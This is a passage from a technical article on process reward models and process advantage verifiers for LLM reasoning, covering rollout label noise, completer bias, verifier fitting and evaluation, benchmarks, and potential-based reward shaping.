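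*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in VisualPRM400K, a dataset of problems with images. The dataset contains 565,096 solutions with 3.17 million steps, each labelled by the any-success rule from 16 completions, or about 51 million completions in total. Only 3.57% of the steps had no successful completion and so counted as errors.

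Li and colleagues trained verifiers on three subsets, each a quarter of the full size, and compared them on steps that people had labelled.

| Subset | Steps marked as errors | Average fraction correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random solutions | 3.61% | 0.859 |
| Solutions with the lowest average scores | 12.57% | 0.601 |
| Solutions with both good and bad steps, topped up at random | 11.02% | 0.716 |

The mixed subset gave the best verifier and the random subset the worst. The low-scoring subset had slightly more error steps than the mixed one but gave a worse verifier. The researchers attribute this to "pseudo-positive" steps, which were labelled good because of one or two lucky completions out of 16. That explanation is consistent with the hard rule, although the two subsets also contain different problems.

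They then ranked solutions by a score that favours a mix of good and bad steps and penalises steps labelled good on the basis of few successful completions. For one of their two models, training on the top 10% of the data matched training on the full set with 95.5% less compute. The saving applies only to training, because the ranking needs the results of all 51 million completions.

### Completer bias

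A completer that is too weak for the problem fails from correct prefixes because it makes its own mistakes later. A capable completer can cause the opposite error by noticing a mistake in the prefix, fixing it and reaching the right answer. In both cases, the fraction of correct completions converges as more are sampled, but it doesn't measure whether the steps in the prefix were right.

Whether this counts as an error depends on what the label is meant to measure. Sun and colleagues treat the estimates as unbiased, which is true if the target is the completer's chance of success. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, regard the same estimates as inherently flawed, because the correctness of a step should not depend on who continues from it. They call a wrong step with a good label a false positive and a right step with a bad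 label a false negative. The first view applies to a PAV, whose labels should measure the prover's chance of success. If the completer is the prover, a label near 0.1 for the false claim is correct. If the developers save money by using a smaller model than the prover, the labels are biased for a PAV too.

The errors are large when the labels are judged by whether each step is correct. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used four open models to label ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first mistake. Each model wrote eight completions per step and applied the hard rule, so the first step with no successful completion counted as the predicted mistake. The labels were wrong for 56.2% of solutions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The test is strict because one wrong label early in a solution is enough to misplace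 the first mistake.

They also had each model attempt every question 16 times from scratch, and called the share of correct answers the model's self-confidence on that question. Predictions that came too early were concentrated on questions with low self-confidence, where the completer often fails whatever the prefix. For the stronger Qwen model, which can repair errors, predictions that came too late were concentrated on questions with high self-confidence. For Llama, they were spread more evenly.

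Some of the early predictions come from sampling noise. Suppose each completion from any prefix of a sound ten-step solution has a 0.3 chance of success. With eight completions per prefix, a given prefix has no successes 5.8% of the time, and at least one of the ten prefixes has none 45% of the time. With sixteen completions, the second figure falls to 3%. But an unsound prefix then also has twice as many chances for a completion to repair the error by luck, so under the hard rule more completions reduce false negatives but increase false positives.

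Larger completers do not solve the problem either. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from seven models with human labels on part of the test set of PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' dataset of 800,000 human step labels. Accuracy was between 61% and 67% for all seven. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect labels, was highest (0.698) for the smallest model, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. A general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.549.

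### Correcting labels for the completer

Ding and colleagues reduce the errors by choosing questions that suit the completer. Their model generates 64 or 128 solutions to each of 7,500 training problems from MATH, which also gives a precise estimate of its self-confidence. When the model usually solves a question, they treat every step of its correct-answer solutions as correct, without sampling further completions. They use step-by-step labelling only for wrong-answer solutions to these questions.

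They then soften the labels around the predicted mistake, because late predictions usually miss the true position by only a few steps. For the two steps before it, the label is

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\hat Q}{\text{self-confidence}},\,1\right)$$

and earlier steps keep their hard labels. If three of eight completions succeed from a prefix and the model solves 60% of attempts at the whole question, the label is 0.375/0.6 = 0.625. The division is meant to put weak and strong completers on a common scale.

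On ProcessBench, the method cut the share of wrong labels from 56.2% to 19.1% for Llama and from 51.8% to 29.4% for Qwen. Part of this reduction presumably comes from leaving out questions that are hard for the completer. The method takes little compute. A 1.5-billion-parameter model produced 101,000 training examples in 174 GPU hours, and the researchers put the inference compute at 6% of that of ordinary sampling.

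The researchers highlight a rise in the ProcessBench score from 19.9 to 59.1 out of 100, but 19.9 is the score of a general mathematics model acting as a judge without verifier training. A fairer test of the label correction compares two verifiers that each had 100,000 examples and help from the same 32-billion-parameter judge. The verifier with uncorrected labels scored 52.5, and the one with corrected labels scored 60.8. The researchers acknowledge that mistakes inside solutions with correct final answers remain undetected.

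Xie and colleagues try to identify completions that repair a faulty step. For each completion that reaches the right answer, a language model judges whether a later step explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If so, the completion counts as a failure for that step. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both completer and judge, agreement with the human labels rose from 61.0% to 68.2%, and F1 rose from 0.521 to 0.685.

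Filtering with the judge removes false positives but leaves false negatives. Relabelling addresses these by training a verifier on the filtered labels, replacing any label that differs from the verifier's score by more than a threshold, then retraining and repeating with a smaller threshold. On 128,000 solutions with about a million steps, the ProcessBench score was 30.4 with plain hard labels, 44.3 with the judge and 57.4 after three rounds of relabelling.

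The relabelling rule relies on strong disagreements usually coming from bad labels rather than bad predictions. The paper justifies this by describing the filtered data as a "low-noise regime", but in its own test, with the completer and judge used for training, the filtered labels matched human ones only 69.3% of the time. The higher ProcessBench scores suggest that the rule helped anyway. The verifier was tested on finding mistakes and choosing among finished solutions, but was not used in reinforcement learning.

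Neither correction belongs in the training data of a PAV, because both move the labels away from the prover's chance of success and towards the correctness of the step. In the equations example, the prover's self-confidence is 0.4, so dividing by it and capping the result at 1 turns the 0.7 after elimination into 1. A restatement that left the chance at 0.4 would also get a label of 1, so the labels would no longer show the progress made by the elimination step. The judge would turn the 0.1 after the false claim into 0 if every successful completion rejects that claim.

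### Dividing the budget

For a given number of completions, developers can either label more prefixes or label each one more precisely. Suppose they draw 1,600 completions for a problem with ten-step solutions. They could use 8 seed solutions with 20 completions per prefix, or 80 seed solutions with 2 per prefix. For a prefix with a true value of 0.3, the standard error of the label is 0.10 in the first case and 0.32 in the second.

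The noisier labels are not necessarily worse. Suppose the third-step prefixes of all these solutions are similar. Sampling 20 completions from each of 8 prefixes gives 160 outcomes, as does sampling 2 from each of 80. If the verifier averaged perfectly over similar prefixes, its prediction would have the same sampling noise with either dataset, but the second would cover ten times as many prefixes. This comparison leaves out the work of writing the extra seed solutions, and a real verifier can fit the noise in individual labels instead of averaging it away.

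Developers can skip the extra completions and copy the final result of each seed solution to all of its steps. Chen and colleagues describe this option as more economical but less accurate. The rest of the seed solution is one sampled completion of each prefix, so the copied result is a soft label with $n$ = 1. If a prefix's true value is 0.3, the label's standard error is 0.46. Since all steps of a solution get the same label, the verifier can only learn which steps help by comparing many solutions.

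Setlur and colleagues tested the trade-off between seed solutions and completions per prefix on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with a Best-of-4 prover. They trained PAVs on datasets of 64,000 to about a million examples, with different ratios of the two, and measured how well each PAV guided a search that kept 128 partial solutions at every step. More seed solutions gave better results with small datasets, and more completions per prefix gave better results with large ones. This is probably because new seed solutions eventually repeat familiar prefixes, which leaves label noise as the larger source of error. Every split in their plot had between 2 and 32 times as many completions per prefix as seed solutions, so the test did not cover splits with more seed solutions than completions. It measured search accuracy, which does not directly show how accurate the advantages were.

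Developers can also choose which prefixes to label. In a random seed solution most steps change the chance of success very little, so many completions go to prefixes that are almost equally good or equally hopeless. The "first pit" strategy looks for the points where a promising solution fails:

1. Spend part of the budget on finding prefixes with a high estimated value.
2. From these prefixes, take solutions that end in a wrong answer.
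3. In each one, find the first step after which the estimated value is 0. This is the first pit.
4. Draw many more completions from the prefixes up to the pit, and add these prefixes and their estimated values to the training data.

Setlur and colleagues found that PAVs trained on such data guided the search better than PAVs trained on random seed solutions, especially when seed solutions were few. Choosing prefixes this way does not bias soft labels from fresh completions, since those labels depend only on the prefix, but it would bias labels copied from the chosen solutions' outcomes, because all of those solutions failed.

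A prefix with an estimated value of 0 may still succeed. If its true chance of success is 0.05, 20 completions will all fail 36% of the time. If developers select prefixes because their completions failed, then label them using the same completions, the labels will be too low on average. The additional completions in the last step reduce this bias, and they remove it if the label uses only the new ones.

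For their final PAVs, Setlur and colleagues used the first-pit strategy and collected over 300,000 labelled prefixes for each base policy. At 20 completions per prefix, this took about 6 million completions per policy. They would have needed about 50 million to estimate each advantage with a standard error of 0.05, if the two values being subtracted were near 0.3.

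## Fitting the verifier and measuring its error

Once the prefixes have labels, developers fit a model to predict each label from the prefix's text. Fitting removes much of the random error in the labels but introduces new errors. The effect of these errors on training depends mostly on how they differ between competing steps, so a verifier can be accurate on average and still give poor process rewards.

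### The recipe for a PAV

Setlur and colleagues start every PAV from the same pretrained model, Gemma 9B, whatever the size of the base policy. They read the prediction $f$ from the model's output for one fixed scoring token at the end of the prefix. Fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy between the prediction and the label, which for a soft label usually has the form

$$-\hat Q\log f-(1-\hat Q)\log(1-f).$$

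For a single prefix, this loss is lowest when $f$ equals the label. If the model gives the same prediction to several similar prefixes, the loss is lowest at the average of their labels, where lucky and unlucky completions largely cancel. Training ran for 20,000 updates of 32 examples each, or about two passes over the 300,000 labelled prefixes.

Squared error has its minimum at the same average. In *AutoPSV*, Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024) used it to fit a verifier to labels copied from each solution's final outcome. When they flagged steps where the verifier's prediction fell by at least half, they detected calculation errors with an F1 score of 0.88. Averaging can therefore extract useful step-level information from very noisy labels, at least where a single step halves the chance of success.

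*From Static to Dynamic* (2025) also fits soft labels by cross-entropy, on the grounds that uncertain labels near 0.5 produce weaker gradients. This is true only when the prediction is already near 0.5. The gradient with respect to the model's raw score is $f-\hat Q$, so a label of 0.5 produces a large gradient when the prediction is 0.9, even if the label came from only a few completions.

Setlur and colleagues also balance the PAV training data, because the labels can be very unevenly distributed. They divide the prefixes into those with $\hat Q$ below 0.5 and those with $\hat Q$ of 0.5 or more, and draw training examples equally from the two groups. Otherwise, a verifier trained mostly on prefixes with low $\hat Q$ could reach a low loss by predicting low values nearly everywhere.

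Balanced sampling also introduces a bias, because it groups prefixes by their noisy labels. Suppose 80% of the labels are below 0.5. A prefix with a high label is then four times as likely to enter a training batch as one with a low label. Among prefixes with a true value of 0.4 and 20 completions each, about a quarter get a label of 0.5 or more by chance, and these overestimates get four times the weight of the labels below 0.5.

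| True value | Prediction of a perfect fit to the balanced data |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 |

The prefixes stay in the same order, but the advantages change. A step from 0.3 to 0.4 appears to gain 0.13 instead of 0.10, and a step from 0.5 to 0.7 appears to gain 0.16 instead of 0.20. Developers could avoid the bias by using one set of completions to assign prefixes to groups and a separate set to label them.

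### Errors that fitting adds

Averaging over similar prefixes works only if their true values are also similar. A verifier with limited capacity may make nearly the same prediction for "8x + 6y = 50" and "8x + 6y = 56", although only the first equation follows from doubling 4x + 3y = 25. It then averages away a real difference in value along with the noise. This is especially likely for alternative steps from the same prefix, because their texts differ only in the last line.

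Skewed data cause a different error, in which the verifier fits rare kinds of prefix less closely than common ones. In the 80/20 example, balanced sampling repeats each high-label prefix about five times during training and each low-label prefix about once. The repetition gives the rarer group more weight but adds no new examples, and it gives the model more chances to memorise the noise in that group's labels.

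Prefixes unlike any in the training data are the hardest to plan for, because the training loss contains no information about them. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of reward model built from the same language models, with the same data and loss. Explicit reward models compute the reward from the language model's internal representation of the response, while implicit ones use the probability that the language model assigns to the response's words. When the researchers paraphrased or translated the test responses, the explicit models ranked them more accurately. On mathematics and code, which were absent from the training data, the implicit models did as well or better. These models score whole responses to general prompts, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about PAVs. Still, it shows that verifiers trained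 on the same data can make different errors on unfamiliar text, and that neither design is more accurate on every kind of unfamiliar text.

### The error of a difference

Because a PAV's advantage is the difference between two predictions, it contains the errors of both. Let the error at each prefix have variance $\sigma^2$, and let neighbouring errors have correlation $r$. The variance of the advantage error is then

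$$\sigma^2+\sigma^2-2r\sigma^2=2\sigma^2(1-r).$$

If a verifier's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the true values vary across prefixes with a standard deviation of 0.3, the verifier explains 89% of the variance in those values. But suppose the true advantages have a standard deviation of only 0.05 and the errors are independent of them. The standard deviation of the errors is then twice that of the advantages.

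| Correlation $r$ | Standard deviation of the advantage error | Share of the variance in estimated advantages that is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.141 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 56% |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 93% |

The correlation can be high because neighbouring prefixes share most of their text. If the verifier overrates every prefix of a problem by 0.1, the error cancels in the difference. Rollout errors don't cancel this way because separate batches of completions have independent errors. With 20 completions per prefix and values near 0.3, rollouts also have a standard deviation of about 0.1 at each prefix. They would need 210 completions per prefix to match the advantage error of a learned verifier with $r$ = 0.9.

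However, a verifier can have a small advantage error and still be useless. A verifier that gave every prefix of a problem the same value would estimate every advantage as 0. Its advantage error would have a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.141 for the noisy verifier in the table's first row. It would therefore have the lower mean squared error, even though its estimates contain no information about which steps help.

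Mean squared error also doesn't distinguish harmless mistakes from harmful ones. Suppose two candidate steps from the same prefix have true values of 0.55 and 0.45. A verifier that scores both steps 0.1 too high still ranks them correctly. A verifier that scores the better step 0.1 too low and the weaker one 0.1 too high reverses their order, yet has the same mean squared error.

| | Better step | Weaker step | Mean squared error |
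|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.55 | 0.45 | |
| Offset verifier | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Reversing verifier | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.01 |

The offset verifier makes the same error on both steps, which acts like a change of baseline, so it keeps their correct order and the correct gap of 0.1. The reversing verifier would reward the weaker step more, and errors of this size and direction reverse the order of any two steps whose true values differ by less than 0.2. But its average error is zero, while the offset verifier's is 0.1, so the reversing verifier would look better if we checked only average bias.

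### Best-of-K values from a learned Q

To get a Best-of-K prover, a developer can train a verifier on the base policy's values and convert each prediction $f$ to $1-(1-f)^K$. The conversion multiplies small errors, and small differences between Q-values, by about $K(1-Q)^{K-1}$. For K = 4, this factor is about 3.4 at $Q$ = 0.05, 0.5 at $Q$ = 0.5 and 0.03 at $Q$ = 0.8.

Suppose a prefix has a true value of 0.05 and the verifier predicts 0.10. The true Best-of-4 value is 0.19 and the converted prediction is 0.34, so the conversion increases the error from 0.05 to 0.16. A step that raises the true chance of success from 0.05 to 0.07 raises the Best-of-4 value from 0.19 to 0.25, so the conversion also increases the signal from 0.02 to 0.07. The signal is about 0.4 times the error both before and after the conversion. Unless the values are exact, a larger K therefore strengthens the error on hard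 prefixes along with the reward.

If the verifier ranks two rival steps wrongly, no choice of K corrects their order, but K does affect which errors matter most. At K = 4, an error at $Q$ = 0.05 has about a hundred times the weight of an equal error at $Q$ = 0.8. The prefixes with the most weight therefore have few successful completions to learn from. At $Q$ = 0.05, a label estimated from 20 completions has a standard error of 0.049, nearly as large as $Q$ itself.

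Fitting a verifier to converted labels would not avoid the problem. The conversion is concave, so noise in $\hat Q$ makes $1-(1-\hat Q)^K$ too low on average. For a true value of 0.05 and 20 completions, the average Best-of-4 label is about 0.17 instead of 0.19. The share of all groups of K sampled completions that contain at least one success is an unbiased label, but it is still noisy.

### Predicting the outcome from early steps

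Setlur and colleagues tested how well their learned scores predict whether a solution will succeed. As the base policy generated each solution, they scored the prefix after every step from the second to the tenth, and predicted success if the score exceeded a threshold. They used a validation set to choose a separate threshold for each step and type of score. The combined score, $Q^{\pi}+\alpha A^{\mu}$, gave fewer errors than $Q^{\pi}$ alone at every step, and the difference was largest at the early steps. They conclude that the combined score is more informative, which would help explain why it guides search better.

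The result also shows that the learned $Q^{\pi}$ was inaccurate. If $Q^{\pi}$ were exact, predicting success whenever it exceeds 0.5 would be the best possible rule, so no other score computed from the prefix could predict the base policy's outcome with fewer errors. Unless chance explains the difference, the PAV helped by correcting some of the other verifier's errors, just as the average of two imperfect forecasts can be more accurate than either one. The exact-value analysis leaves out this benefit of learned verifiers.

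But the test compares prefixes from different solutions, so a verifier can do well on it by separating easy problems from hard ones. The test doesn't measure whether the verifier correctly ranks alternative next steps from the same prefix.

### Three tests on fresh completions

A developer can measure a verifier's errors more directly by sampling new completions from prefixes that the current base policy writes. The tests below start with the most general and end with the one most specific to training.

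**Calibration.** If a verifier is calibrated, about 60% of the prover's completions succeed from prefixes it scores near 0.6. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) sets up a test of this with eight solutions per question and eight completions from every prefix. Eight completions are enough to check the average over a large group of prefixes, but too few to measure the error at any one of them. If the true success rate is 0.3, the estimate from eight completions has a sampling variance of 0.3 × 0.7 / 8, or about 0.026, so a verifier with a mean squared error of 0.01 would appear to have one of about 0.036. Testers can subtract the sampling variance or draw a few hundred completions per prefix.

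*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) reports that process reward models are often poorly calibrated and overestimate the chance of success. Its correction uses the verifier's internal representation of the prefix as well as its score, and substantially improved calibration for verifiers that already ranked reliably. Simpler corrections replace each score with a function of that score alone. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), three of these had limited effect when fitted to a held-out fifth of the data with 16 completions per sample. Such a correction could repair the offset verifier by subtracting 0.1, but it can't separate two prefixes with the same score and different chances of success.

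A verifier can also be well calibrated without distinguishing between steps. In the equations example, the prover succeeds 70% of the time after elimination, 10% after the false claim and, say, 40% after a restatement. The base policy takes these steps with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so on average 40% of the prover's completions succeed. A verifier that predicted 0.4 after every first step would be perfectly calibrated on these prefixes but would estimate every advantage as 0.

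**Rank agreement within a prefix.** To catch that failure, the developer samples several next steps from the same prefix, estimates each step's value from fresh completions by the prover, and counts how often the verifier ranks a pair correctly, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 50%, and Kazemnejad and colleagues' value networks scored barely higher.

With 100 prefixes, four steps from each and 200 completions per step, the test takes 80,000 completions, little more than 1% of the 6 million used for each of Setlur and colleagues' training sets. When step values are near 0.3, the estimated difference between two steps still has a standard error of 0.046, so the reference estimates will put some close pairs in the wrong order. It is therefore better to report agreement separately for pairs with estimated gaps above and below 0.1.

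If the verifier ranks steps poorly, the developer can train it to rank them directly. *MedCoast* (2026), a system for biomedical questions, trains its verifier on pairs of prefixes with the same parent, using a loss that accounts for the gap between their scores. A verifier trained only on such pairs learns the differences between rival steps but not their absolute values, so the formula for Best-of-K values does not apply to its scores.

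**Correlation with the base policy's advantage.** The last test checks whether the verifier's errors favour steps that are good or bad for the base policy, because the gain from an update contains the covariance between ε and $A^{\pi}$. For each sampled step, the developer multiplies the verifier's error by the base policy's advantage, then averages the products. In the earlier example of two rival steps, suppose the base policy chooses them equally often and has the same advantages as the prover, +0.05 and −0.05. The true covariance between the prover's advantages and the base policy's is 0.0025. The offset verifier leaves this unchanged, while the reversing verifier adds −0.005, which brings the total to −0.0025.

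A few completions per step are enough here if the test covers many steps, because independent sampling errors average out. The completions used to measure the verifier's error need to be separate from those used to measure the base policy's advantage. If the prover and base policy were the same model and one set of 20 completions were used for both measurements, a lucky set would raise the measured advantage and lower the measured error. For values near 0.3, this would lower the covariance by roughly 0.01, which is enough to make a good verifier look harmful.

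All three tests need repeating on new prefixes as the policy changes, because their results go out of date. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy measured on a fixed benchmark can mislead when the current policy's outputs differ from those in the benchmark. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) also concludes that verifier error shifts during training.

### What the benchmarks measure

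The standard benchmarks for process verifiers test whether the verifier can find mistakes. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains that the ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on solutions that contain an error and its accuracy on fully correct ones. A verifier that is right on 80% of the faulty solutions and 40% of the correct ones scores 53. *PRMBench* (2025), which derives its cases from Lightman and colleagues' human labels, combines F1 scores for faulty and correct reasoning into a final score.

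A PAV with no error could do badly on such a benchmark. In the equations example, the prover's chance of success after a correct restatement is 0.4. An evaluator that counts every score below 0.5 as a mistake would mark this correct step as wrong, even though the PAV's score is exact. If the prover often repairs mistakes, a wrong step can score above 0.5 and be counted as correct.

The difference in targets may explain a result in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026). On ProcessBench, verifiers trained on rollouts gave correct and incorrect steps almost the same distribution of scores. The paper's method widened the separation by about 80% and separated the steps more clearly than a PAV-style baseline did. This helps with finding mistakes, but it is weak evidence about whether the scores measure progress.

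Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Save the Good Prefix*, that benchmarks test whether a verifier finds the first incorrect step, while most training methods maximise its raw scores. They therefore use the verifier in training only to find the first error, so that it does the same task the benchmarks test.

The measured gap between two verifiers can also depend on the benchmark. In *Stop Summation* (2025), Skywork-PRM-7B scores 42.1 on ProcessBench and PURE-PRM-7B scores 57.5, but on PRMBench they are almost level, at 65.1 and 65.3.

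### Whether measured accuracy predicts training gains

Most of the evidence on this question comes from models that score whole responses. It suggests that accuracy helps identify very weak verifiers but doesn't reliably rank the others. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the link between reward-model accuracy and policy performance as poorly understood. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, attributes this partly to how rarely researchers report a verifier's agreement rate alongside its effect on training.

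*R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy in the same set-up with each of two reward models that had similar scores on three benchmarks. The measured reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other's performance collapsed.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, compared verifiers more broadly, on medical, legal and financial tasks where language models graded answers against lists of criteria. They measured each verifier's agreement with stronger reference models as an F1 score. On the hard medical tasks, a verifier with an F1 of 0.54 gave poor results. Two others both had an F1 of about 0.76, but when used to train an 8-billion-parameter policy, Gemma 4 26B produced one of the best policies and Qwen3 8B produced one that scored below the untrained model. The researchers note that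 F1 measures whether verdicts on single criteria are correct, whereas training depends on the relative rewards of competing responses to the same prompt. Rank agreement therefore matters at the level of whole answers too.

Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025) strongly predict how well a reward model picks the best of several finished responses, but performance in reinforcement learning also depends on whether the policy and the reward model come from the same model family. Setlur and colleagues used Gemma models for both, so their results don't show how a PAV would perform with a policy from another family.

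*ScalePRM* (2025) found that how a verifier reaches its scores can matter more than whether it scores steps. It compared three language-model verifiers used as rewards in training. The verifier that judged only outcomes led to an average accuracy of 33.5%, and the one that judged steps directly led to 34.0%. A verifier that wrote out its reasoning before judging each step led to 41.1%.

The most direct test of which errors matter is in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so they could compute exactly which features caused each decision and give every explanation an exact reward. They then built flawed verifiers and, before training, measured their average distance from the exact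 reward and their selection error, or the chance of preferring the worse of two explanations. The model's true reward was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two final values, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used in training | Average distance | Selection error | True reward after 150 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Some features merged | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
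| 5% random noise per feature | 0.051 | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| No penalty for irrelevant features | 0.090 | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| 15% random noise per feature | 0.156 | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only whether cited features suffice | 0.239 | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |

The verifier with no penalty for irrelevant features has a much smaller average distance than the one with 15% noise, but their selection errors are similar, and they did similar damage. Another verifier used an outdated copy of the program with one rule missing. In two runs, its scores ended 0.31 and 0.38 below the exact rewards, but the true rewards reached 0.875 and 0.840, within the range of the exact verifier. As with the offset verifier, its scores were mostly in the right order despite being at the wrong level.

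Selection error did not fully predict how far the true reward fell. A verifier that checked only the decision had the worst selection error, 0.504, but the true reward fell only to 0.714. Almost every explanation stated the right decision and so received the same score, which left 137 of the 150 updates with no training signal. The direction of the errors also mattered. At the same selection error and share of informative updates, verifiers that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them.

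In repeat runs with different software and models, the verifier that checks only whether the cited features suffice did damage in all ten cases, though in three the damage was within two standard errors of zero. The damage was much smaller than in the original runs, and the researchers could not explain why. The evidence therefore supports using selection error to warn that a policy may lose performance more than it supports using it to predict how much. The experiment also rewarded each short explanation as a whole, so it does not show how well rank agreement between single steps predicts the results of training on long mathematical solutions.

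## Turning verifier scores into rewards

A verifier scores prefixes, but the policy gradient needs a weight for each step. Developers can turn scores into weights in several ways, and the choice determines which steps a scoring error affects and whether the error changes the average update or only adds noise.

### One solution under four rules

For one correct four-step solution to the equations example, the verifier scores the bare problem 0.4 and the prefixes after the first three steps 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9. The fourth step completes the solution, so its value comes from the answer key and is 1.

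Under the *sum of values*, each step's reward is the score of the prefix it produces, and its weight is that reward plus the rewards of all later steps. Reinforcement learning normally adds later rewards because a step can affect everything that follows it. Under the *own difference*, the weight is the score after the step minus the score before it, which is how a PAV estimates an advantage. Under *differences summed to the end*, the weight is that difference plus the differences of all later steps. Under the *minimum*, the step with the lowest score and all earlier steps get that score as their weight, and later steps get 0.

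Suppose the verifier overrates the prefix after the second step by 0.2, scoring it 0.8 instead of 0.6. An arrow marks each weight that changes.

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of values | 3.2 → 3.4 | 2.5 → 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Own difference | 0.3 | −0.1 → +0.1 | 0.3 → 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Differences summed to the end | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 → 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Minimum | 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.6 → 0 | 0 | 0 |

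The loss of 0.2 on step 3 does no harm on average, because every possible third step starts from the same overrated prefix and would lose the same 0.2. The error therefore acts as a baseline. The gain of 0.2 on step 2 does do harm, because a different second step would have led to a different prefix with a different error. Under the own-difference rule, this error makes a harmful step look helpful. The sum of values has the same problem and also passes the error back to step 1.

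Under the minimum, the effect depends on which prefix the verifier misscores. Here the error moves the lowest score from the second prefix to the first, so step 2 loses all its weight. If the verifier had overrated the prefix after step 1 instead, scoring it 0.9, no weight would have changed.

### Why summed differences cancel

Write $f_k$ for the score after step $k$, $f_0$ for the score of the bare problem and $H$ for the number of steps. The weight of step $k$ under the summed rule is

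$$(f_k-f_{k-1})+(f_{k+1}-f_k)+\dots+(f_H-f_{H-1})=f_H-f_{k-1}.$$

When the score differences from step $k$ onward are added up, the sum telescopes: every score between the first and last cancels. If the last term is the true outcome $R$, the weight on step $k$ is $R-f_{k-1}$. The score $f_{k-1}$ depends only on the prefix before step $k$, so it is a baseline and adds nothing to the average gradient, however wrong it is. The policy therefore gets the same average update as it would from the outcome reward alone. If the developer also keeps a separate outcome reward and gives the summed differences a process weight α, the weight on step $k$ becomes $(1+\alpha)R-\alpha f_{k-1}$, which makes the average update larger without changing its direction.

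The verifier can still change the noise in the gradient estimate, and in the example with three opening steps, even a fairly inaccurate verifier reduces it. The variance was 0.130 with the plain outcome reward and 0.046 with the exact value, 0.5, as the baseline. A verifier that scored the bare problem 0.3 would give a variance of 0.065. One that scored it 0.7 would give 0.046 again, because 0.5 and 0.7 are equally far from the best baseline in this example, 0.6.

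The errors cancel only if the last term is the true outcome and the sum runs to the end of the solution. If the last term is the verifier's score $f_H$ instead, any error in it reaches every step. For example, if the verifier scores a finished but wrong solution at 0.9, every step gets credit as if the answer were nearly right. If a developer adds up only the next three differences, the score at the third prefix stays in the weight, along with its error.

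### Potential-based shaping

An older and more general result covers the summed rule. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that a developer can add rewards to a task without changing which policies are best if the reward added for each move from one state to the next is the difference in a potential, which can be any function of the state. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other addition may make a worse policy look best, unless it only rescales the whole reward by a positive factor. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by characterising all the reward changes that preserve a task's optimal policies.

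Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that if an agent can return to a state it has already visited, the added rewards around that loop should sum to zero. Otherwise, the agent can collect them forever by repeating the loop. Rewards defined as differences in a potential always sum to zero around a loop.

Each step makes a text longer, so it never returns to an earlier prefix. The closest equivalent to a loop is a step that leaves the chance of success unchanged, such as restating the problem. If the reward is the raw value, the model receives the full score each time it takes such a step. If the reward is the difference between the values before and after the step, it receives zero.

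Step rewards are safe only if their total doesn't favour one finished solution over another for reasons other than the outcome. Writing them as differences in a potential doesn't guarantee this, because any step rewards for a text can be written that way. Each prefix has only one history, so the running total of its rewards can serve as the potential. Value differences that end in the true outcome are safe because they total $R-f_0$. Rewarding each step with its raw value favours longer solutions, because the total grows with the number of steps.

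The original theorem assumes that the potential stays fixed. According to the notes *Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that change over time. A developer could therefore retrain the verifier during a run, as long as the scores within each solution still cancel. The notes also cite Wiewiora's 2003 result that adding the potential to an algorithm's initial Q-values has the same advantages as shaping. Shaping can therefore be seen as a way to improve the algorithm's starting estimates without changing its goal.

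### Whether the PAV reward is a shaping term

Setlur and colleagues claim, in an appendix to the conference version of their paper, that $\alpha A^{\mu}$ is a potential-based shaping term. They take the prover's value as the potential and conclude that an optimal policy for their combined reward is also optimal for final answers. Each advantage is indeed a difference between two of the prover's values. But the theorem is about rewards that the algorithm goes on to sum over the rest of the solution, and the PAV update does not sum them. It weights each step by

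$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha A^{\mu}(s,a),$$

in which $Q^{\pi}$ already accounts for everything that happens later, while $A^{\mu}$ covers only the step itself. This follows from their objective, which takes its prefixes from the previous version of the policy and treats them as given. A step therefore gets no credit for the prover's advantages on the steps after it.

Suppose that we did sum the prover's exact advantages to the end. From prefix $s$ they would come to $R-V^{\mu}(s)$. Averaged over the ways in which the base policy might finish, the full weight of a step would be

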